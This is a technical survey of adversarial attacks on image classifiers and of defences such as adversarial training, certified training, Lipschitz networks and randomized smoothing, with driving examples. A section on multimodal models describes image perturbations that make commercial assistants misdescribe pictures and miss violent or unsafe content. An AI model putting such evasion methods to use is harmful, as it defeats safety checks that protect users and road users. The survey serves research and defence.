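Suppose a small colour image has 3,072 values and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each value by eight grey levels, always in the direction that lowers the score, reduces the score by 0.96. If the directions were random, most of the changes would cancel out and the score would typically move by only 0.017, about 55 times less. An image with a score of 0.5 would therefore keep a positive score under practically any random noise of that size, but the chosen changes would make its score negative. The ratio between the two effects is the square root of the number of values, so it would be 480 for a dashcam frame with 230,400 values.

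Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, tried this on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε = 0.25, a change of 64 grey levels, its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent. People can still read the altered digits because the originals are almost pure black and white.

A neural network has no single weight for each pixel. It does have a gradient, which is a list showing how fast the network's error would rise or fall if each pixel changed slightly. Training already relies on gradients, so computing one is cheap. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the error L:

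x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L(x))

One such step with ε = 0.25 made a digit-recognition network misclassify 89.4 per cent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. A step of 0.007, less than two grey levels, changed the label that a much larger network gave to a photograph.

The gradient changes as the image changes, so a stronger search takes many small steps. It recalculates the gradient after each step and brings any pixel that has changed too much back to the allowed limit. This method is called projected gradient descent, and *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) describes it as the attack most used in practice. It requires access to the network's weights, which makes it a "white-box" attack. A "black-box" attacker doesn't have the weights, but can send the model many images and study its outputs, or prepare an image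 on a different network, which often fools the target too.

### Are networks too linear?

Researchers found that adversarial inputs fill whole regions of the possible images, not the rare, isolated pockets they had earlier supposed, as *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) recounts. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. Designers choose units such as ReLU partly because nearly linear networks are easy to train. The linear explanation accounts for why an attack can succeed with a single gradient step. It also suggests why adversarial inputs transfer between networks, since networks trained for the same task would learn similar weights. This explanation was generally accepted by 2016, according to *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial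 Examples* (2016).

The linearity explanation is false if taken literally. A ReLU network is exactly linear as long as none of its units switches on or off, so the explanation predicts that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same linear region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) checked this and found that the path between the two images crosses many regions, noticeably more than a path in a random direction. A looser version may still hold, because a function can bend many times and still rise steadily overall. But linearity doesn't mean that every possible classifier must fail. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a deep network can represent a function that resists small changes to its input, though ordinary training doesn't encourage it to learn one.

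### Features that predict well and break easily

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that networks rely on patterns that are predictive but fragile. For example, a faint texture might be more common in photographs of cats than of dogs, so a network trained only to label correctly will use it. A change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can reverse that texture.

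"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) describes an experiment in which researchers altered photographs slightly so that a network gave each one a different label, then stored each photograph with that wrong label. A picture that plainly showed a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It did far better than chance, even though its training labels looked wrong to humans. The small alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in photographs of real cats. This also explains transfer, in which an image altered to fool one network fools another, because different networks trained on similar photographs can pick up the same patterns.

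The experiment doesn't show that all adversarial inputs work this way, and some may exploit quirks of one network. Its result is consistent with the looser linear explanation, because a weighted sum can detect a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels, and many tiny changes can reverse that pattern.

### Does robustness cost accuracy?

If fragile patterns help a network to label ordinary images, a network that ignores them should make more mistakes. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved a theorem to this effect in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. In a version of their example, a classifier receives one solid measurement, which is +1 or −1 and indicates the right class 95 per cent of the time. It also receives 10,000 faint measurements, each of which averages +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with random variation of about 1.

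A single faint measurement is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 varies by only 0.01, so its sign is right about 99.9 per cent of the time. An attacker who may shift every measurement by 0.06 can turn an average of +0.03 into −0.03, and a classifier that relies on that sign is then right about 0.1 per cent of the time. A classifier that uses only the solid measurement is right 95 per cent of the time, with or without the attack. The paper's theorem implies that no classifier in this example can match both the first one's accuracy without the attack and the second one's accuracy under it, because any classifier that is at least 99 per cent accurate without the attack is at most 19 per cent accurate under it.

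The conflict arises because the attack makes the faint measurements of one class look exactly like those of the other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues replied that real image classes are much further apart. They found that in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the closest training images with different labels differ by about 0.21, or 54 grey levels, in at least one value. Attacks are usually limited to changes of eight levels. An attacker therefore can't turn one of these images into another with a different label, and some function labels all of them correctly even under changes somewhat larger than that limit.

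This shows that those images don't force the trade-off, but it doesn't show that anyone can find a function that also works on new images. A program that compared each new image pixel by pixel with the stored ones would mislabel many of the new images. Learning a robust classifier may also be harder than learning an ordinary one. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) cites theoretical results in which robust training needs far more examples or computing time.

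In practice robustness still reduces accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 networks trained to resist attack with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the 30 robust networks were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same design. On CIFAR-10 the difference was 7.9 points where Bunzel could match the design exactly, and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, it was 14.0. Two of the 186 were slightly more accurate than their ordinary counterparts. The average accuracy of robust ImageNet networks rose from 62.6 per cent for those published in 2019 to 77.4 per cent for those published in 2024, so part of the earlier loss came from the training methods of the time. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) nevertheless reports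 a modest loss with its own defence and treats it as normal.

### What the inevitability theorems assume

Several theorems seem to show that adversarial inputs must exist. They rely on concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional spaces. In such a space, almost every point lies close to any region that isn't extremely small.

*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studied an artificial case in which a classifier must tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. If the classifier is wrong on 0.1 per cent of a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, at least half of all points on that sphere lie within about 0.056 of a mistake, wherever the mistakes are. Two random points on the sphere are typically 1.4 apart. Even a tiny error rate therefore means that small changes can turn many correctly classified points into adversarial inputs. A classifier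 that measured the distance from the centre would make no mistakes, so this argument wouldn't apply to it.

Two other results cover every classifier, even a perfect one. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi assumed that a smooth generator produces the images from random numbers with a bell-shaped distribution. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, instead assumed that each class is spread out among all possible images. They take a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the possible images, and draw a random image from that class. With a probability of at least

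1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

the classifier either mislabels the image or has an adversarial input within a distance ε of it. Here ε is the ℓ2 distance, and the exponent includes a later correction. U is the highest density of the class, which is 1 if the class is spread evenly over all possible images and grows as the class becomes more tightly packed.

With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is 99.3 per cent, so almost every image would be vulnerable. In a small colour image, a distance of 1 is equivalent to changing each of the 3,072 values by less than five grey levels. But a class with U = 1 would consist of random static. Real photographs are concentrated in a tiny part of the space because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike.

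Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, estimated how tightly the images in each class are packed. For each class in three image collections, they computed the volume of a box that just contained all its images. At 32 by 32 pixels, classes of photographed vegetable seeds filled, on average, about as much space as if each pixel value could use only 45 per cent of its range, and at 96 by 96 pixels, about 5 per cent. With the density measured at 32 by 32 pixels, the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 28, a change large enough to turn any image into a plain grey square.

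The estimate is rough because each class of seeds had only 300 photographs. The researchers made 100 altered copies of each one, but a box around more varied photographs would be larger. Still, the densities are so far from what the theorem requires that it has no useful implications for these images. Shafahi and colleagues call the question of whether adversarial inputs are inevitable ill-posed, because the answer depends on the images, the attacker and how one measures distance. They also note that the theorem applies only to classifiers that label every image. It does not cover a classifier that may answer "don't know", although an attacker could then alter images to get that answer.

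The failure of the assumption doesn't prove that a robust classifier exists. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) showed that a robust classifier requires tight packing, but that tight packing guarantees one only if the classes are also well separated, which is very hard to check for real photographs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore attacked 192 trained networks. They found that smaller changes were enough to fool the networks as the resolution increased. For one network trained to resist attacks, the root-mean-square change that fooled it on 90 per cent of the starting images fell from about 4 grey levels per value at 64 by 64 pixels to 1.7 at 400 by 400. Forcing a particular wrong label, such as "green light" for a red one, took only slightly larger changes than causing any error at all. The researchers leave open whether the geometry of images or the design of networks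 is responsible.

An experiment by Shafahi and colleagues counts against resolution as the root cause. They enlarged handwritten digits by copying each pixel into a block of identical ones. Ordinary networks became easier to fool on the larger digits. But they also proved that the best possible classifier would be no easier to fool once ε is scaled to the larger image, so the networks were weaker than they had to be. Networks were much easier to fool on small photographs with about as many values as the enlarged digits, even after robust training, which suggests that varied and complicated images are harder to protect.

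### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training gives a network what ordinary training leaves out. At each step, a program attacks the current network and then adjusts the weights so that the attacked images get their correct labels. In the form that Yan and Yin give, the aim is to find the weights θ that minimise

average over training images of [ max L(θ, x′) for ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ]

The maximum is the worst error within the limit. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, for the same reasons that verification is slow, so training uses the largest error that a gradient search finds.

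Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit network with images altered by their one-step attack. Its error rate on attacked images fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, and its error rate on ordinary digits also fell slightly. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped, because random changes mostly cancel out. Two versions of that training left error rates of 86 and 90 per cent on attacked images.

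The 17.9 per cent applied only to the one-step attack, and others soon broke networks trained this way by taking several steps. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a network trained with the one-step attack at eight grey levels that labelled 84.89 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, but 0.00 per cent under a stronger set of attacks. Training bends such a network's error function so that the gradient at the original image points in a direction that doesn't help the attacker. A single step then no longer reaches the adversarial inputs, although they still exist.

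Other defences were designed to make the gradient useless. If a program rounds every pixel to a few levels before the network receives it, a very small change usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and an attacker's search has no direction to follow. The defence then scores well in tests that rely on the gradient. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can replace it with a smooth approximation during the search, or use a method that needs no gradient. Shafahi and colleagues list several defences presented at a leading conference in 2018 that other researchers broke the same year. They included image compression, random alterations of the input, and a generative model meant to clean the image.

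A failed attack is weak evidence that a model is robust, because it tests only a few of the images in the perturbation set. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on true robustness, and a better attack can only lower that limit.

### The best scores so far

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, reduces this problem by giving every network the same demanding test, AutoAttack. It combines four attacks, one of which needs only the network's scores and no gradient. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack reduces nearly every ordinary network to below 10 per cent accuracy. The top entries that Bunzel lists in 2026 are all from 2024, by Amini and colleagues.

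| Images | Largest change | Correct, unaltered | Correct under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 grey levels | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 distance of 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 grey levels | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | 4 grey levels | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The best ordinary networks correctly classify 99.5 per cent of CIFAR-10 images and 91 per cent of ImageNet images. Even on CIFAR-10, the easier of the two collections, changes of eight grey levels make the most robust network misclassify about one image in four.

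More computing power would improve robustness only slowly. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues measured how robustness on CIFAR-10 grows with the size of the network, the amount of training data and the quality of artificial training images. They used the results to train a network that classified 74 per cent of images correctly under AutoAttack, about three points above the previous record. Amini and colleagues raised this to 75.3 per cent by filtering out small variations inside the network. But Bartoldson and colleagues' curves level off at about 90 per cent, and even approaching that would take an impractical amount of computation.

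They showed people the altered images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90 per cent. Some of these images no longer clearly matched their labels, so a network that kept the original labels would arguably be wrong. This makes the last ten points a poor target. *Beyond Accuracy* reports a related criticism, that AutoAttack can alter images so strongly that the changes are easy to detect. Neither point explains why the best network is still about 15 points below 90 per cent.

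### Models that answer in words

Multimodal models, which process text and images together, have learned from far more pictures than these classifiers, but that has not made them robust. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 of them in *One Attack to Fool Them All*. They altered each of 1,000 photographs by up to 16 grey levels, aiming to make a model describe a different, randomly chosen photograph. They prepared the images using three freely available versions of CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, without querying the target models. An attack counted as successful if a language model rated the target's descriptions of the two photographs as sufficiently similar.

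With changes of up to sixteen grey levels, the attack succeeded on average 77.1 per cent of the time against ten leading commercial models, including 77.2 per cent for GPT-5.4, 80.9 per cent for Gemini 3.1 and 81.6 per cent for Claude 4.6. The lowest rate among all 24 models was 49.2 per cent, for Seed 2.0. With changes of up to eight grey levels, the average for six of the commercial models was 47.7 per cent. The figures for eight are the fairer comparison with the classifiers above, because changes of sixteen grey levels can be visible in smooth areas such as sky.

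More reasoning didn't reliably help. On GPT-5.5, the attack's success rate rose from 64 per cent without reasoning to 70 per cent with reasoning set to high. In a second test, the models had to recognise images showing violence and other unsafe content. GPT-5.5 recognised 76.3 per cent of them before the attack and 9.1 per cent after it. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 65.7 to 1.0 per cent.

An attack published in 2025 succeeded only 2.1 per cent of the time against the same ten commercial models, so anyone who tested them with that attack alone would have thought them nearly immune. The new attack works better partly because it targets patterns that appear in several late layers of CLIP and that other image networks seem to share. A language model that receives a misleading summary of the picture has little else to go on, so *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026)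 attacks only the part of a model that processes the image. This also means the attacker does not have to compute gradients through the rest.

### Stickers, projected light and shadows

All these attacks change the pixels after the camera has recorded them, so an attacker needs access to the data. A physical attack changes the scene instead. It has to work from different distances and angles and in different light, but it doesn't have to be faint. A black sticker on a red sign changes the pixels it covers by far more than any ε in the tests above, yet it can still look like ordinary vandalism.

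In 2018, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues fooled a classifier by putting black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The classifier misclassified it as the same wrong sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8 per cent of video frames filmed from a moving car. The researchers had trained the classifier themselves, so they knew its weights. It also only had to identify a sign, not find one in a street scene.

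In 2021, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues used a projector to shine a pattern onto a stop sign. The pattern fooled sign classifiers and object detectors in up to 99 per cent of cases across a range of angles and distances, but only when the surroundings were not bright. Projected light leaves no trace once it is off, which would make such an attack hard to investigate.

Shadow attacks, by contrast, need strong light. Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported in 2022 that well-chosen shadows, added digitally, made classifiers misread 98.2 per cent of images in a set of US road signs and 90.5 per cent in a German set. In trials with real shadows and a moving camera, the classifiers misread signs more than 95 per cent of the time. The attack needed no access to the classifiers' weights. A certificate for one known shadow outline is of limited use against such attacks, because the attacker can choose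 another outline.

In 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues tried published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of cars on sale and found a much lower overall success rate than earlier studies would suggest. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but most did not carry over to others. One likely reason for the low rate is that many of these systems keep a sign in memory after detecting it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign then has to prevent detection in every frame as the car approaches, because a single correct detection is enough to store it. The same memory would prolong the effect of a false sign detected only once.

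## Do provably robust models close the gap?

Because scores against known attacks are not guarantees, some developers build or train networks in ways that make certificates easier to obtain. They measure certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model labels correctly and is proven to keep labelling correctly under any change up to a stated size. If the proofs are sound, this is a lower limit on the model's accuracy on those images under any attack within that size, including future ones.

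### Putting the bounds into training

Adversarial training makes a network harder to fool but barely easier to verify. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs that an attack had altered by up to two grey levels. The network labelled 88.2 per cent of unaltered test images correctly, and 73.3 per cent under AutoAttack. A branch-and-bound verifier, given up to ten minutes per image, certified the network as robust on only 1.2 per cent of the first 500 test images. The share of images on which the network is robust could be almost anywhere between 1.2 and 73.3 per cent.

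Certified training changes the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Let the "lead" be the correct label's score minus that of its strongest rival. For one image and its perturbation set,

interval bound ≤ smallest true lead ≤ lead under attack

Adversarial training increases the correct class's lead over the other classes under attack. Certified training raises a lower bound on that lead, computed by interval bound propagation, and an image is certified when the bound is above zero.

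This makes proofs easier because training now favours networks with narrow ranges. As in the attack on a linear classifier, changing each input by up to ε can move a unit's sum by up to ε times the sum of its absolute weights. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* gives this expression for a whole layer. With weights of 3 and −3, the sum can move by up to 6ε, and with weights of 1 and −1, by up to 2ε. Smaller weights therefore tighten the bounds, but they also make the network less sensitive to faint details that help it tell objects apart.

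The loss also penalises errors in the bounds themselves. For the small absolute-value network, interval analysis gives an upper bound of 2 instead of 1. Training on that bound discourages the network from computing an absolute value, although no attacker could exploit the difference. Linear relaxations give tighter bounds, but networks trained with them have usually turned out worse than those trained with plain intervals. One explanation, cited in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), is that tighter relaxations make the loss less smooth and so harder to reduce step by step.

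Recent methods mix the two kinds of training. One of them calculates the loss from

(1 − λ) × lead under attack + λ × interval bound

with λ between 0 and 1. If the lead under attack is 0.8, the interval bound is −1 and λ is 0.25, the mixture is 0.35. This number is not a valid bound, so a verifier still has to find the certificates after training. A small λ preserves more accuracy and leaves more of the work to branch and bound.

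De Palma added a teacher to this method. During training, the new network also had to keep its internal values close to those of the adversarially trained network. It labelled 81.6 per cent of unaltered images correctly and 70.7 per cent under AutoAttack, and the verifier certified 64.4 per cent of the first 500 images. Its accuracy was 6.7 points lower than its teacher's on unaltered images and 2.6 points lower under attack, but most of its robustness was now provable.

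The table gives De Palma's averages over several training runs. The older results come from the same method without a teacher.

| Images | Largest change | Correct, unaltered | Correct under AutoAttack | Certified | Older result: unaltered / certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 grey levels | 81.6% | 70.6% | 64.4% | 79.8% / 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 grey levels | 55.2% | 36.4% | 35.1% | 54.1% / 34.9% |
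| ImageNet, 64 by 64 pixels | 1 grey level | 28.6% | 18.4% | 14.1% | 26.4% / 13.6% |

At eight grey levels, the proofs cover nearly every image that the network still gets right under attack. But the network gets only 55.2 per cent of ordinary images right, whereas the best adversarially trained network gets 93.6 per cent right, and 75.3 per cent under attack. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limitation at this size of change, and notes that networks of another design do better. Melis and colleagues also use a teacher, but train the student to imitate the teacher's output probabilities instead of its internal values. In a common set-up, this raised certified accuracy by up to 5.4 points over imitating internal values.

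### Limiting how fast scores can change

The other design makes the network itself change slowly. A network has a Lipschitz constant of L if moving the image by an ℓ2 distance r moves its list of scores by at most L × r. If the winning label leads by m, no rival can overtake it within

R = m / (√2 × L)

The √2 allows for an attacker who lowers the winner's score and raises a rival's at the same time. With m = 0.5 and L = 1, the certified radius is 0.35. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that the calculation needs only one run of the network and works for any new image.

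Every ordinary ReLU network has a Lipschitz constant, but the easy way to bound it, multiplying the layers' constants, usually gives a number too large to be useful. Ten layers that can each double a distance give L = 1,024, so even a lead of 10 would yield a radius of only 0.007. Designers therefore hold each layer to a constant of 1. Many use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Training must then produce large leads, because if L = 1 but the leads are tiny, the certificates are valid but cover only tiny changes to the image.

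The restriction rules out some of the most successful parts of modern vision models. Attention, which links the patches of an image in a vision transformer, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have built substitutes, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older design that detects local patterns.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) combines information from neighbouring positions by shifting some of the network's internal values sideways, up or down, instead of using attention or convolution. The shifts leave distances unchanged and take little enough computation that the network can be trained with two billion parameters, compared with fewer than 100 million in the ImageNet models it replaced. Certified accuracy rises slowly with size. On 400 of the ImageNet categories, about sixteen times as many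 parameters raised it from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent at radius 1.

### A vote among noisy copies

Randomized smoothing leaves the network's design alone. It takes any existing classifier, called the base classifier, and labels an image by a vote:

1. Make many copies of the image and add independent Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
2. Run the base classifier on each copy and count the labels.
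3. Return the label with the most votes, and use its count to calculate a lower bound on p, the probability that a noisy copy gets this label.
4. If the bound is above one half, calculate a certified radius from it.

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that the winning label of an ideal vote, with unlimited copies, cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. The reason is that moving the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The old and new clouds overlap, so the vote cannot change abruptly. The worst possible base classifier separates the labels by a flat boundary at right angles to the movement, and in that case the winner's probability falls to

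Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

The winner's worst-case probability falls to one half exactly when r = R. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. A movement of 1 could reduce the winner's probability to about 0.63, which is still a majority.

The formula covers the worst case, in which all the other votes go to a single rival. *Position* (2025) gives a version that also uses an upper bound on the runner-up's share. If the winner has 60 per cent and the runner-up 10 per cent, the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.38 with that version, compared with 0.13 from the winner's share alone.

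A radius of 1.16 allows only a tiny change when it is spread across a whole image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and adding b to each one moves the image by b × √150,528, or about 388b. The certificate therefore covers a uniform brightness shift of at most 0.003, about three quarters of a grey level. When a cloud halves the light, a bright pixel can drop by 55 grey levels. The same drop in every value moves the image by about 84.

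### What the vote costs

For a large network nobody can calculate p exactly, so the lower bound must be estimated from a sample. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses 10,000 copies and allows a probability α = 0.001 that the bound is false. To certify p = 0.99, the winner then needs about 9,930 votes rather than 9,900. Even a unanimous vote shows only that p is at least 0.9993, so the radius can never exceed about 3.2σ. At σ = 0.5 the maximum is 1.60, and ten times as many copies would raise it only to about 1.91.

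Certifying one CIFAR-10 image this way took 14 seconds on average on a fast consumer graphics card. A camera that takes 25 frames a second leaves 0.04 seconds for each. Choosing a label without certifying a radius takes far fewer copies, but even 100 would take about 0.14 seconds at the same speed.

The error probability also applies to each certificate separately. A car that certified 25 frames a second would produce 90,000 certificates an hour, and on average up to 90 of them could have too large a radius. The proof would not hold for those frames, though their labels may still be correct.

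The program abstains unless the lower bound on p is above one half. With 5,100 votes out of 10,000, the bound is only about 0.495, so the program abstains. This can happen even inside a certified radius, because near its edge the winner may have only a bare majority, which a sample often cannot confirm. The theorem guarantees the result of the ideal vote, but a limited number of copies may not produce an answer. A designer therefore has to decide what the car should do when the program abstains.

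More noise enlarges the radius for a given p but makes the copies harder to recognise. At σ = 0.5 the standard deviation of the noise is about 128 grey levels, half the pixel range, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) points out that smoothing tends to perform poorly because ordinary base classifiers do not withstand such noise. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues put a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise, in front of the classifier. Sun and colleagues tested this combination on CIFAR-10:

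| Noise σ | Correct, unaltered | Certified at radius 0.5 | Certified at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% |

The zero follows from the sampling limit, since 3.2 × 0.25 is only 0.8. Sun and colleagues let a second network choose σ for each image. They smooth this network as well, because an attacker could try to change its choice, and certify only the smaller of the two radii. This raises the average time to about 23 seconds an image.

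### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The next table compares the newer results for ℓ2 distance with those they replaced. Each pair of figures gives accuracy on unaltered images followed by certified accuracy.

| Images | Radius | Newer method | Unaltered / certified | Older method | Unaltered / certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | LipNeXt | 92.7% / 81.7% | BRONet | 87.2% / 78.3% |
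| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | LipNeXt | 92.7% / 55.8% | BRONet | 87.2% / 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | Smoothing, σ chosen per image | 70.5% / 45.3% | Multiscale | 76.5% / 39.2% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | LipNeXt | 57.0% / 41.2% | BRONet | 52.3% / 40.7% |
| ImageNet | 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% / 22.4% | LiResNet | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | Smoothing, σ chosen per image | 74.0% / 48.0% | Multiscale | 75.0% / 41.0% |

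BRONet and LiResNet are earlier networks with a limited Lipschitz constant, and Multiscale is an earlier way of varying σ. For a single radius, the 2022 method with a well-chosen fixed σ certifies more than its 2025 successor, with 57.0 per cent on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 and 52.4 per cent on ImageNet at radius 1. The successor's advantage is that one model works reasonably well at both small and large radii. LipNeXt leads by only half a point on ImageNet at radius 0.14, although BRONet had extra artificial training images there and LipNeXt did not.

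At radius 1 on ImageNet, smoothing certifies more than twice as many images as LipNeXt and loses far less ordinary accuracy. But LipNeXt's certificates have no sampling error, and each needs only one run of the network.

Some reported figures are much higher. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 82.0 per cent on CIFAR-10 where the sum of all pixel changes is at most 1, compared with 59.4 per cent for the best earlier method it lists. But it calculates the effect of the noise on a locally linear approximation of the network. The resulting radius is a certificate only if the approximation's error has a proven limit.

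### Why smoothing fails for per-pixel changes

An ℓ2 certificate of radius R also covers independent changes of up to R/√d to every pixel value, where d is the number of values in the image. In a CIFAR-10 photograph d is 3,072, so a radius of 0.5 covers changes of up to two grey levels. The 57.0 per cent from smoothing with a fixed σ can therefore be compared with the 64.4 per cent from certified training, and is not far below it. Covering eight grey levels requires a radius of 1.74. At radius 1.75, the best smoothing result in Sun and colleagues' comparison is 8.8 per cent, against 35.1 per cent for certified training.

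Larger images make this much worse. At 224 by 224 pixels, eight grey levels require a radius of about 12.2. Even with p = 0.99, σ would have to be 5.2, which is more than five times the range from black to white. No classifier could recognise anything under that much noise.

Three papers from 2020 proved limits on how much other kinds of noise can help. Blum, Dick and colleagues showed that any noise which guarantees a per-pixel change ε for every base classifier must have a standard deviation that grows at least in proportion to ε√d in 99 per cent of the pixels. This lower bound is seven times as high for an image of 224 by 224 pixels as for one of 32 by 32. Kumar, Levine and colleagues showed that for a wide range of distributions that treat each pixel independently, the largest per-pixel change that smoothing can certify shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, a rate Gaussian noise already achieves.

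Yang, Duan and colleagues proved a limit of the same order for any smoothing method that uses only how often the base classifier gives each label. All these limits describe what happens as images get larger, so they don't rule out useful results on small images. They also don't apply to methods that use more information about the network, such as certified training and Lipschitz networks.

### Adding noise to the light instead

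For a change of light, the vote can vary the lighting instead of the pixels. Suppose a program multiplies every pixel in a copy by eᵗ, where t is a Gaussian random number with standard deviation τ and differs from copy to copy. If the light on the scene has already multiplied the image by eˢ, the two factors combine into eˢ⁺ᵗ. A change of light therefore just moves the centre of the random numbers, and the smoothing theorem applies to s in place of the image:

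label unchanged for |s| < τ Φ⁻¹(p)

With τ = 0.2 and p = 0.99 the limit is about 0.47, which covers every factor from 0.63 to 1.59. Halving the light multiplies a stored pixel by about 0.73 after the camera's brightening curve, so this certificate would cover that change. The formula doesn't include the number of pixels because s is a single number, so the 2020 theorems don't rule this out. Unlike a verifier that uses the brightness and contrast formulas, this method works with a base classifier of any size.

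*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) mentions work that extended smoothing to rotations and shifts in 2021 and to a general class of meaningful image changes in 2022. As with verifiers, the proof covers only changes that fit the formula. A formula that multiplies every pixel by eˢ, for example, covers a passing cloud but not a shadow across half the road, and it no longer fits once a pixel saturates. Rounding to whole grey levels causes a smaller mismatch, so the certificate has to include some margin for it.

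### Certificates on the road

Certificates for test images do not apply to new frames, but smoothed and Lipschitz models can calculate one for each new frame. If an attacker has altered the frame by less than the certified radius, the model gives it the same label as the unaltered frame. But the car cannot measure how much the attacker altered it. A sticker that turns 100 white pixels black changes an image by √300, or about 17, far more than any radius in the tables.

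Certified accuracy could be much lower on frames unlike the test images, such as those taken at dusk. An average can also hide large differences between classes. The same 2025 paper on majority votes cites a finding that smoothing shrinks the regions of images assigned to each class and makes accuracy uneven between classes. A model could therefore have high certified accuracy overall but low certified accuracy on pedestrians.

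A wrong label can also be certified. The largest LipNeXt model mislabels 43 per cent of unaltered ImageNet pictures, and some of those wrong labels may have certificates. Certified accuracy counts them all as failures, but only because the test set is labelled, and a car on the road has no such labels to check against. If glare hides a pedestrian, the model might label all 10,000 noisy copies of the image "no pedestrian", and the unanimous vote would give that wrong answer the largest possible radius. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require access to the true answer while the model is in use, and that no current method comes close to this.

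## How does a perception error pass through a symbolic reasoner?

A neuro-symbolic system combines a perception layer with a symbolic reasoner. The reasoner never receives the image, only the symbols that the perception layer outputs, and it applies its rules correctly even when those symbols are false. An argument is valid if its conclusion has to be true whenever its premises are true, so a valid argument with a false premise can have a false conclusion. Someone who checks each step of the reasoning will find no mistake.

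Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use a simplified driving rule that shows this:

pedestrian or red light ⇔ stop

Suppose glare hides a pedestrian, and the perception layer reports neither a pedestrian nor a red light. The rule says the car must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light, so the reasoner proves that the car need not stop. The proof is correct for those symbols, but the car drives towards the pedestrian. In the braking rules of Manginas and colleagues, "red light or car in front" implies "brake", but not the reverse, so the reasoner can't prove anything about braking when both symbols are missing.

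A false symbol doesn't always change the action. If there is both a red light and a car in front, the network can miss either one and the rule still requires braking. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) describes a similar case from a task of answering questions about pictures of simple objects. The network got an object's size wrong, but the answer was right because the program happened not to use that object.

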